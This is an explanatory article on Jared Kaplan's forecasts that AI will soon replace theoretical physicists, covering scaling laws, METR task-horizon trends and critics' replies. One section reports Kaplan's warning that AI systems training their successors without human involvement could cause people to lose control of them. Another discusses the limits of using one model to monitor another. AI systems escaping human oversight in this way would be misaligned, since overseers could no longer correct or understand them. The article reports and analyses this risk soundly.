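# Jared Kaplan's forecasts that AI will automate theoretical physics and scientific research

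## Kaplan's move from physics to AI, and his early view

Jared Kaplan is a theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and is its chief science officer. He has forecast several times that AI will take over much of the work of theoretical physics and, eventually, of science in general. By January 2026, he thought there was a 50% chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists within two or three years. He worked in theoretical physics for about fifteen years, then helped find the regularities in AI training on which he bases much of his confidence in these forecasts.

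### What a theoretical physicist does

Theoretical physics uses reasoning and calculation rather than experiments. A theorist first chooses a problem, ideally one that is unsolved but solvable, then sets it up by deciding which particles or forces to include, which approximations to allow, and what would count as an answer. Next the theorist does the calculation, which can run to hundreds of pages, and checks it, for example by seeing whether the result reduces to a known one in a simple case or whether two methods agree. Last, the theorist interprets the result and decides what to do with it. Theorists constantly return to earlier steps, since a failed check often means that the set-up was wrong. Physicists who argue over whether AI can "do physics" often have different steps in mind, and a system that calculates without error may still need a person to pick the problem.

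Scattering amplitudes, Kaplan's early research area, are a good example. A scattering amplitude is a formula physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. For each set of incoming and outgoing particles, it gives a complex number, and the square of that number's size gives the probability. Experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, compare the rates they measure with those calculated from the amplitudes, and a mismatch could point to an unknown particle.

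The textbook way to calculate an amplitude is to draw a diagram for every way the interaction could happen and add up the contributions. The number of diagrams grows fast. Two gluons (the carriers of the strong nuclear force) turning into four already require 220 of them, even in the simplest approximation. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor conjectured that for one family of gluon collisions, the whole sum equals a single short expression for any number of gluons. They tested the formula against cases they could work out, and two other physicists proved it two years later. The advance came from suspecting that a simple answer existed despite the laborious calculation. The study of such patterns, which physicists call amplitudeology, has since become a research area of its own. The science journalist Natalie Wolchover, in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (2026), describes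 it as an effort to rewrite the equations of particle physics in a new mathematical language that might also extend to quantum gravity.

### Why he left physics

Kaplan earned his doctorate at Harvard. His thesis was titled "Aspects of Holography", according to *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, the Hertz Foundation's profile of its former fellow. Holography here is the idea that a theory with gravity inside a region can be equivalent to a theory without gravity on the region's boundary. At Harvard in the 2000s he worked with Nima Arkani-Hamed, one of the best-known theorists of his generation, and Wolchover credits the two with starting lines of amplitude research that physicists still pursue. Kaplan later joined the faculty of Johns Hopkins University.

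He has described his reasons for leaving in two places. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025), a Y Combinator talk to young founders, he said he had gone into physics because his mother wrote science fiction and he wanted to find out whether anyone could build a faster-than-light drive. He moved from collider physics to cosmology to string theory and became "a little bit frustrated, a little bit bored", because the field was not advancing quickly enough. His complaint had some basis. In 2012 the Large Hadron Collider had found the Higgs boson, the last missing piece of the accepted theory of particles, but nothing beyond that theory had turned up since. Wolchover's column is largely about the consequences, including the loss of talented people to data science and AI, and she uses Kaplan as an example.

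Friends, several of them later co-founders of Anthropic, kept telling Kaplan that AI was becoming important, but he did not believe them. Researchers had been working on it for fifty years, and the methods he had learned about as a student had not excited him. By 2019, when he left physics, he had changed his mind. He told Wolchover that AI had seemed likely to progress "faster than almost any field in science historically". He staked his career on that expectation before most of the evidence he now cites for it existed. He also has a commercial stake in it, since Anthropic sells the kind of system whose abilities he forecasts.

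Kaplan's move was more gradual than the date suggests. His best-known AI paper, from January 2020, lists him at both Johns Hopkins and OpenAI, where he then helped build the language model GPT-3. The Hertz profile still lists him as an associate professor at Johns Hopkins.

### Language models and how they learn

A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then train further to carry out tasks. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it assigns to the token that came next.

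The second stage relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts at a task to make them more likely. In 2022 Anthropic did this by showing people two responses from an early Claude and asking which was better. Rewards can also come from an automatic test, such as whether a program runs correctly or a mathematical answer is right. In the Y Combinator talk, Kaplan said that models were improving fastest on tasks that can be tested this way, because right and wrong are so clear, and that developers still needed subtler reward signals to teach things like good research taste. This is the ability to judge which problems are worth working on and which approaches are promising. Reinforcement learning therefore suits a theorist's calculations and many of the checks, but it doesn't currently suit choosing the problem, because it may take years to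 find out whether the choice was good.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan's main contribution to AI began, by his account, with a deliberately naive question. Everyone in the 2010s said that big data mattered, so how big should the data be, and how much did it help? To find out, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. They measured each model's prediction error, or loss, on text it had not seen. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

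The loss fell along smooth curves called power laws. A scaling law is a measured regularity of this kind, relating a model's prediction error to computing power, data or model size. The one that matters most for forecasting relates the loss *L* to the computing power *C* spent on training, provided that the developer divides that power sensibly between a larger model and more text:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

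*C<sub>c</sub>* is a constant that the researchers fitted to their measurements, and it cancels out when two training runs are compared. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, which is a drop of about 11%. For example, a model with a loss of 3 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%. Ten times the computing power would lower the loss to about 2.67 and raise that probability to about 7%. Halving the loss would take 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the computing power.

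Those are poor returns, and Kaplan and colleagues said that they diminish. But the regularity of the relation impressed them. It held over eight orders of magnitude of computing power, and details of the model's design, such as its depth and width, made little difference. A company could therefore estimate before an expensive training run how well the resulting model would predict text. Kaplan and colleagues also expected the trend to end, because human text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. Their equations began to contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, though they thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

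Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected part of this recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, finding that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Given ten times the computing power, the 2020 paper had advised a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text, whereas the new result implied about 3.2 times of each. They attributed much of the difference to the earlier study's fixed training schedule, which had made short runs look less effective than they could be. To test their result, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on the same computing budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Many developers now train small models on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, because small models are cheaper to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

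The correction changed how to use computing power, but not the finding that using more of it well lowers the loss. Kaplan seems to have drawn a general lesson from episodes like this. In 2025 he said that whenever scaling had appeared to fail in the previous five years, the cause had been a mistake in the training, and that he would still suspect a mistake first. His record gives him grounds for that suspicion, but the suspicion also means he would probably be among the last to accept that a trend had really ended.

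### From a lower loss to physics research

None of these equations contains a term for research. The loss is an average over all the tokens in a large sample of text, and nearly all of those tokens have nothing to do with physics. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting names, idioms and punctuation. The key step in a derivation may be only a handful of tokens among billions, so it barely affects the average. Even a perfect forecast of the loss three years from now would therefore not show whether a model with that loss could find an amplitude that physicists had missed.

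In the closing discussion of their 2020 paper, Kaplan and his co-authors left open whether a falling loss translates into better performance on useful tasks, and warned that a smooth curve can hide abrupt changes in ability. They borrowed a physicist's phrase, "more is different", and compared the loss to the economy, whose steady growth doesn't show which inventions lie behind it. An ability might therefore appear well before anyone expected it, or fail to appear even if the loss kept falling for years.

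Tests of particular skills fill some of the gap. Dacey (2023), in *Will AI chatbots replace physicists?*, reported an experiment by Colin West of the University of Colorado Boulder, who gave two successive versions of ChatGPT a 30-question test of basic Newtonian mechanics. The older version, built on GPT-3.5, got 15 right, and the newer one, built on GPT-4, got 28. But the test is for students, every question has a known answer, and ChatGPT did not have to choose the problems or set them up. Basing a forecast about research on results like West's requires assuming that progress on short questions with known answers will carry over to long projects without known answers, which the scaling laws do not establish.

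### Possible, but not "very soon"

Kaplan's first recorded view on AI and physics comes from a 2023 episode of the Nature and Science Podcast, *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan*. The interviewer, Don Murphy, a former deputy director of the US National Park Service, asked whether AI could take on the deep questions of physics without physicists' prejudices. Kaplan thought it could, but he did not expect it to happen "very soon".

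Kaplan said that intelligence runs along a spectrum from single-celled organisms through mice, dogs and dolphins to people, and that nothing suggests it has to stop there. A system much more intelligent than humans would therefore understand the laws of physics much better than they do. This reasoning had little to do with scaling laws. He admitted that he was simplifying, since species differ in their skills and not just in how much intelligence they have. If the argument works, it shows that such a system is possible, but not when it might be built. It also leaves out a difficulty particular to fundamental physics, where a lack of data may limit progress as much as a lack of intelligence. The particle physicist Mikhail Shifman had asked Wolchover in 2012 how anyone was supposed to guess something about nature without guidance from experiment.

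In the same interview, Kaplan said that any of us could outdo Shakespeare by writing every possible book and picking out the best ones. That would take good judgment and more computation than anyone could ever perform. Theorists can't go through every possible physical theory either, so they need a sense of where to look. This research taste is the part of their job for which reward signals are hardest to get.

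He was already much bolder about the pace of AI in general. He thought AI researchers had become timid because their field had overpromised in the 1960s and 1970s. A physicist could look at the trends with "fresh eyes", and to him they pointed to large and continuing gains in intelligence.

The date of the interview is uncertain. The Nature and Science Podcast episode is a rerun, and Murphy introduces it as a 2023 conversation, but he also says he recorded it just as Kaplan was starting at Anthropic, which Kaplan and his colleagues founded in 2021. Kaplan talks about GPT-3, released in 2020, as the most recent model. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Nature and Science Podcast* lists no interview with him between July 2021 and early June 2026, and Goodpods' *A Journey Through Nature and Science*, which covers the same show under an earlier name, traces the show back to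 April 2020. If the original went out on that feed, it was most likely released in the first half of 2021. In that case, Kaplan took nearly five years to move from "not very soon" to even odds within two or three years. If Murphy's date is right, he took about three.

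## 2024 and 2025: the case that AI could outdo human theorists

On 5 June 2024, Kaplan gave a half-hour talk by video link at Strings 2024, the annual string theory conference, which CERN hosted near Geneva. String theory attempts to describe every particle and force, including gravity, as the vibration of tiny strings. In the abstract of the talk, *Human Level AI by 2030?* (2024), he called it plausible that AI would be better than humans at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade.

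### The argument at Strings 2024

In the slides, Kaplan argued that progress in AI generally had been easy, because researchers got most of it by adding computing power and data rather than by inventing complicated algorithms. He also argued that the scaling laws made this progress predictable and that the largest systems were approaching human level. Although challenges remained for "literally automating science", he saw "no compelling blockers at all".

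He compared AI training with the brain to show how near human level might be. The largest training runs used about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A brain with 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each firing about once a second, performs about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in a lifetime if each firing counts as one operation. He called this estimate "ultra naive", and nobody knows how many computer operations one firing is worth. He also conceded that AI learns perhaps a thousand times less efficiently than people do, but thought that only its capability mattered for its impact. That is reasonable for programming, where examples are plentiful, but inefficient learning could matter more for new research problems, which come with few examples.

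Kaplan also explained how one capable system could become a large workforce. The computing power needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of words it learns from. Since the two should grow in step, doubling a model's size quadruples the computing power needed to train it but only doubles the computing power needed to run it. He reasoned that by the time a developer has enough hardware to train a very capable model, the same hardware can run at least millions of copies. His own figures give slightly fewer. A model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters that learned from 10<sup>13</sup> words could write another 10<sup>13</sup> words with roughly the computing power its training took. Over a hundred days, that is about a million words a second, or a million copies each writing one word a second.

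Kaplan's biggest doubt had once been whether AI could reason. He noted that general AI systems tended to be worst at reasoning and mathematics, which make up much of a theorist's work. By 2024 he thought the problem was tractable, because models could work through a question in writing before they answered it. He called long-term planning a "big doubt for some", but he expected models to learn it by imitating people, and thought the only real challenge was getting them to recognise and fix their own mistakes.

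He also worried about a shortage of training data, because models were already learning from about as much text as all the world's books contain, but he didn't expect it to stop progress. He estimated that the human-written internet held about 10<sup>15</sup> words, a hundred times as many as a large training set, and video would add much more. If model size grew in proportion, a hundred times the text could support ten thousand times the computing power, provided the extra text was good enough. A year later, in TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Jared Kaplan on the Future of AI Agents* (2025), he said data would eventually constrain pre-training, but that developers had much further to go with reinforcement learning.

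The objection he found most compelling was that if AI was going to automate knowledge work in about five years, its share of the economy should already have been much larger. He didn't answer this objection in the slides. He also thought it "definitely possible" that he was simply crazy.

### Replies from Woit and Natelson

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of string theory, discussed the talk in his blog post *Strings 2024* (2024). He published the post the day before the talk and updated it after seeing the slides, complaining, correctly, that they contained little about AI doing theoretical physics. Kaplan's premises concern AI as a whole, and he didn't explain in the slides how a system that is roughly human-level in general would outdo specialists.

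Woit doubted that AI would do really creative work in such a subject, but he agreed that it would probably soon be better than the conference's speakers at what they were doing. This was partly an insult, since he considers string theory a failed programme. But he also gave a concrete example, saying that string theorists were already using language models to calculate with huge numbers of candidate solutions to the theory and to approximate the geometry of its hidden extra dimensions. He wished Kaplan had discussed where that work was going. The two may have disagreed less than it seems. Kaplan's abstract doesn't specify whether "better than humans at theoretical physics research" means writing the average paper faster and with fewer errors, which Woit expected of AI, or having the ideas that other physicists build on for decades, which he doubted.

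The physicist Douglas Natelson raised a more basic objection in the comments. He couldn't see how language models would advance theoretical physics when they failed at elementary quantities. When he asked which weighs more, one pound of feathers or two pounds of hammers, every model he had tried answered that they weigh the same, apparently because the question resembles a well-known riddle in which both weights are one pound. Another commenter, Meng, replied that GPT-4 had answered correctly. Natelson tried again, and Google's Gemini now got it right. So did the search tool Perplexity, which had been wrong the night before, but Microsoft's Copilot was still wrong. He conceded that AI could automate rote calculations well, such as working through diagrams order by order, but still thought that a lack of mathematical literacy would be a "showstopper" for much of what interests physicists.

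Natelson's example was a poor basis for a forecast, since it was partly out of date within a day. His underlying worry was better founded, because a model that matches a question to a familiar one can get a standard calculation right and still go wrong where a new problem differs from the familiar one.

Woit's readers also discussed whether AI could search the possible versions of string theory for one that matches the real world. One suggested copying AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Two others objected that AlphaFold had learned from many thousands of solved proteins and that laboratories could test its predictions, whereas string theory has no solved cases to learn from. Kaplan was confident that more data would turn up, but more text and video would not supply such cases.

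### A shorter timetable

By the following spring Kaplan's timetable had shortened. The technology writer Azeem Azhar interviewed him for the podcast episode *Are we ready for human-level AI by 2030* (2025), published on 1 April. According to the episode notes, Kaplan expects human-level AI in two to three years instead of by 2030, which would mean between spring 2027 and spring 2028. The wording is the show's and concerns AI in general, so it is weaker evidence of his view on physics than the Strings abstract.

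A week later, on 8 April, he spoke by video to physicists at the Perimeter Institute in Canada. His talk's title, *Human Level AI by 2030* (2025), still used the old date. The organisers of the institute's *Theory + AI Symposium* had invited participants to imagine theoretical physics 25 years ahead, much further than Kaplan had in mind.

### Progress "just by thinking"

In the Y Combinator talk of 16 June 2025, he explained why he singled out physics. He said more computing power would let models complete longer tasks, until perhaps millions of them working together could do the work of whole organisations, and eventually of the whole scientific community. Mathematics and theoretical physics stood out because there "you can make progress just by thinking". Computers can speed up thinking, which is most of a theorist's work, but greater intelligence can't do much to speed up the cell growth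 that biologists have to wait for. Kaplan therefore imagined AI systems making 50 years' worth of progress in theoretical physics in days or weeks.

Doing fifty years of work in two weeks is a 1,300-fold speed-up. Suppose, for illustration, that a field has 10,000 theorists. A million equally able AI copies would supply a hundred times as much labour, so each would have to work 13 times as fast as a person. That isn't absurd if one grants that the copies are equally able. But if a result depends on ten earlier ones in sequence, extra copies can't start on it until those are done. Theorists also need unexpected observations. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which few theorists had expected, and a million AI copies could not have made that measurement by reasoning alone.

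Kaplan thought the things AI still lacked were "relatively simple". Models needed organisational knowledge, the context people pick up over years in a company or institution, and memory to track their progress through long tasks. They also needed finer oversight, a grasp of nuance on hard, fuzzy tasks, to supply the subtler rewards that research taste requires. All three matter to a theorist. She may know from a colleague that an approach failed years ago, though nobody published the failure, and she may need to remember months later why she dropped a term.

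In the worst case, he said, the industry could teach such things by building more and longer tasks and continuing to train on them, and he thought it had enough money to do so. But he thought it would be ridiculous to train an AI to become a professor by waiting six or seven years to see whether it got tenure. He preferred to have a second model monitor the first and give it feedback along the way.

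People can often judge work that they couldn't have done themselves, but Kaplan said in the same session that he thought AI's ability to judge was much closer to its ability to produce. This is a problem for his plan, because a supervising model of similar ability may miss many of the mistakes it is supposed to catch. Kaplan concluded that people would have a major role, at least for now, as managers who check the work. The problem is worse for research taste, since no automatic test can settle a disagreement between the two models.

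### Why he expected more from biology

When the interviewer asked how AI would benefit the world, Kaplan turned to biology. He said some problems need depth, such as a theorem that takes one mathematician a decade to prove, while others need breadth, and he thought biology had more of the second kind. Pre-training exposes a model to far more fields than any one expert can master, so the model may connect findings that no single person would. He suspected that this ability was going unused, and said biomedical researchers had told him that current models, with the right set-up, could already produce useful insights for drug discovery.

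Theoretical physics and biology suit AI for different reasons. AI can do theoretical physics without a laboratory, but the hardest problems require depth, where Kaplan thought models were still catching up. In biology, the breadth they already have is useful, but someone must then test the ideas in living cells or patients. He gave no date for either field in this talk.

### The task-horizon arithmetic

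Kaplan relied on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for his claim that AI would take on ever longer work. A task horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is measured. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task, fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to do a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

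Kaplan told the Y Combinator audience that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. If it starts at *H*<sub>0</sub> and doubles every *d* months, the time *t* it takes to reach *H* is

$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{H_0}\right)$$

The best models had a horizon of about an hour when METR published the trend in March 2025. The table starts from that horizon and compares Kaplan's figure with a more recent one of 3.6 months.

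| Length of task | Doublings from one hour | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | 3.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 4.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 6.4 years | 3.3 years |

At the pace Kaplan quoted, AI would be able to do month-long tasks in mid-2029 and year-long ones in the summer of 2031. That is hard to reconcile with human-level AI in two or three years, and it is later than even his 2030 date if human-level research means projects that take a person a year. Meeting those dates would require either faster progress or a less demanding standard for human-level work.

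The trend did turn out to be faster. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is about 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. On the seven-month trend, models would not have reached that point until spring 2028. At the faster pace, they would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027 and year-long ones in mid-2028.

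An audience member asked Kaplan why the horizon should grow exponentially when the gains from scaling look much more modest. He said he didn't know, but guessed, in line with his 2024 remark about planning, that a model gets stuck when it fails to detect a mistake, so catching one or two more might let it get twice as far. For example, if a model has a 1% chance of going irretrievably wrong at each step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. If the risk falls to 0.5%, that rises to about 138 steps. Small improvements in reliability can therefore make much longer tasks possible, provided that the model can detect its mistakes. This is easy when a mistake crashes a program, but a badly chosen physical assumption may produce pages of consistent algebra before anyone notices.

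### What the extrapolation assumes

The doubling time seems to be the most robust part of the measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the latest pace.

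Extending the line to a month or a year is riskier. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January task suite, and estimated the rest. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable, and its November update added longer tasks.

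Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly the same difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early growth was easy to achieve, but it can't explain the recent doublings, which came above that range.

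The larger assumption for physics is that success on METR's tasks carries over. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the human times had little background on each task, so a "month" here means a month for a capable newcomer rather than for a theorist who has spent ten years on the problem. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter time horizons, and models did worse on messier tasks. A shorter horizon in physics would not by itself delay Kaplan's forecast much, because a horizon a tenth as long as that in software, but doubling just as fast, would lag by only a year.

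A slower rate of growth would be much more damaging, and there is some evidence for it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style time-horizon estimates with data that OpenAI and Google released on research work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the latest pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had released less of it, so Kaplan may have seen different results inside the company.

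In its November update, METR also tested judgment more directly. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is a small part of research taste, which Kaplan had said 17 months earlier was missing.

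## January 2026: a 50% chance that theorists are mostly replaced

Kaplan made his best-known forecast in Natalie Wolchover's column in the science magazine Quanta on 26 January 2026. Wolchover had asked particle physicists whether their field had a future, and several talked about new colliders. CERN wants to dig a 91-kilometre tunnel for a successor to the Large Hadron Collider, but its member countries won't formally commit the money before 2028. American physicists want a machine that collides muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. It would take roughly 30 years to develop and build. Kaplan thought planning ten years ahead was "kind of irrelevant".

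### What he predicted

In January 2026, Kaplan gave a 50% chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists "in two or three years", that is, between early 2028 and early 2029. He said AI would "pretty autonomously" write papers as good as those of Nima Arkani-Hamed, with whom Kaplan had worked as a student, or Edward Witten, the most prominent string theorist. He also said that if anyone is building a collider in ten years, it will be AI rather than humans.

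Kaplan gave a probability only for the replacement of theorists, and stated the collider claim without qualification. The two claims are consistent if the chance of replacement stays the same from year to year. A 50% chance within two and a half years would then become about 94% within ten, because the chance that theorists haven't been replaced would halve every two and a half years. But if AI hasn't replaced theorists by 2029, the most likely reason is that it has run into some obstacle, which should lower the chance for the following years.

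The comparison with Witten also makes the forecast more demanding than replacing most theorists would require. Most theorists don't write papers like Witten's, so AI could take over much of the field's ordinary output while falling well short of him. But a few brilliant papers by AI would leave most theorists with plenty to do. Kaplan seems to have expected AI to match the best theorists and to produce many papers at that level. In 2024 he had called it plausible that AI would be better than humans at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade. He gave no probability then, so it is unclear how much his confidence had grown, but he had brought the date forward.

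His conclusion about planning is weaker than the forecast. The forecast leaves a 50% chance that AI doesn't replace most theorists, in which case CERN's decision in 2028 matters as much as ever. The decision may matter even if AI does replace them. In 1981 Witten proposed that undiscovered particles only slightly heavier than the Higgs boson might explain why the Higgs is so light. The Large Hadron Collider should have been able to produce them, but it found none. A paper as good as Witten's can still be wrong about nature, so an AI that wrote such papers would also need a collider to test them. Kaplan could reasonably reply that physicists should wait and let AI design a better and cheaper machine, but that argument depends on how soon such an AI arrives.

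Kaplan has a large financial interest in people believing him. 周 (2026), in *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的*, reported that Anthropic would list its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of up to about $1.4 trillion. Investors will pay more for a company whose product can do the work of scientists than for one that sells a good programming assistant. The interest extends to claims about AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, concluded that building such AI was Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it.

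### The decision over AI that trains AI

In a December 2025 interview with The Guardian, a month or so earlier, Kaplan said that AI would be able to do "most white-collar work" in two to three years, according to Landymore in *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment*. Theoretical physics is white-collar work, and the dates are almost the same as those he gave Wolchover. His physics forecast therefore looks like his general expectation applied to the field he knew best.

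The interview was mainly about automated AI research, in which AI systems build and train their successors. Kaplan expected that people would have to decide whether to allow it between 2027 and 2030, and he called this the "ultimate risk". Developers already use large models to train smaller ones, but the smaller model mostly catches up with the larger one. Kaplan was worried about a process in which each AI trains a more capable one and people stop being involved.

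If that went well, he expected AI to match or surpass human intelligence and to bring scientific and medical advances. If it went badly, people might lose control of the systems or no longer know what the systems were doing. He was optimistic about keeping AI aligned with human interests until it matches human intelligence, but said that once nobody is involved in the process, "you don't really know". He also said that progress might stop and AI might never get better than it was then, though he didn't believe it.

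Landymore was suspicious of such warnings of doom, pointing out that they also serve as advertising because they assume the product is enormously powerful. He added that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and others doubted that language models could ever become the kind of systems Kaplan feared. The suspicion is fair, but it doesn't show whether AI is speeding up AI research, which outsiders can try to measure.

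### How the loop would shorten the wait

People improve language models by proposing a change, writing the code, running an experiment and working out what the result means. If a model does part of this work, the next model arrives sooner, and since it is more capable, it can do a larger part. Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop and that each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. The first five generations then take just over three years instead of five, and the total time for all generations, however many there are, never exceeds 48 months:

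$$12 + 12(0.75) + 12(0.75)^2 + \dots = \frac{12}{1-0.75} = 48$$

People call this runaway an intelligence explosion. It disappears if improvements get harder to find. If each generation takes a third more research than the one before, the gap between generations stays at 12 months. Experiments also need chips, and a model that thinks faster doesn't quickly produce more of them.

The effect would reach every science because language models are general. A model that a company improves for programming can also do algebra or read papers on cell biology, so a faster development cycle at the AI companies gives physicists, chemists and doctors better models sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* names science and healthcare as the main beneficiaries and, like Kaplan, warns of a greater risk of losing control. Theoretical physics would be affected early because it has few experiments to wait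 for.

Kaplan's forecast for physics could come true without the complete loop. In the example above, the second generation arrives after 21 months instead of 24, so a loop that began in January 2026 would have made little difference by early 2028. By his own dates, people might not face the decision until 2030 of whether to let AI train its successors unsupervised, and AI could have replaced most theorists a year or more before then. The forecast does need ordinary progress to continue, perhaps with AI doing much of the research under human direction.

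Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a more specific forecast for the complete loop from his co-founder Jack Clark, who in May 2026 gave a chance of more than 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. That is just before the later of Kaplan's two dates for physics, so the successor would come too late to contribute much to replacing theorists by then. A month later, Clark told Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that AI progress would speed up in the coming years. Kaplan appears not to have publicly restated or revised his physics forecast between February and early December 2026.

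### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, the nonprofit whose task horizons Kaplan relied on in 2025. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

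The figure rests largely on an Anthropic index that combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

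A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. On a simple reading, Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, and would move at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, just before Kaplan spoke to Wolchover. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year.

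Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way.

In August, Anthropic's own figures for the speed-up from AI were slightly lower than METR's, whereas one would expect them to be higher if Kaplan were simply part of a company that exaggerates. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic publicly reported a large speed-up that still fell short of a doubling. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In METR's *Review of the "Risks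 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

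Google DeepMind had reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded less sure in an interview published on 29 November, when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A company can automate nearly all of its coding and still have to wait for people to decide what to try next.

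The size of the speed-up matters for Kaplan's forecast. The three years to January 2029 would contain six years of progress at the old rate if the pace has doubled, or about four if it is 1.4 times as fast. The measurement covers tasks with clear answers, so it is little guide to research taste.

### Cesarotti's reply

Cari Cesarotti, a postdoctoral fellow in CERN's theory group, was the first physicist to answer Kaplan, in the same column. She was sceptical that AI would replace theorists. She had noticed that chatbots make mistakes, and she thought physics students relied on chatbots too heavily. "AI is making people worse at physics," she told Wolchover. She thought the field needed people who read textbooks and sit down to think of new solutions to the hierarchy problem, which is the question of why the Higgs boson is so much lighter than the scale at which quantum effects of gravity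 become important. Witten's extra particles should have solved this problem.

The mistakes are poor evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2028, because a particular failure can quickly go out of date, as Natelson's example of the feathers and hammers had shown. Her remark about students is more interesting, but it doesn't count against the forecast, since AI will overtake people sooner if they get worse at physics while it gets better. If Kaplan is wrong, though, physics will suffer, because it will depend on a generation that let chatbots do the exercises.

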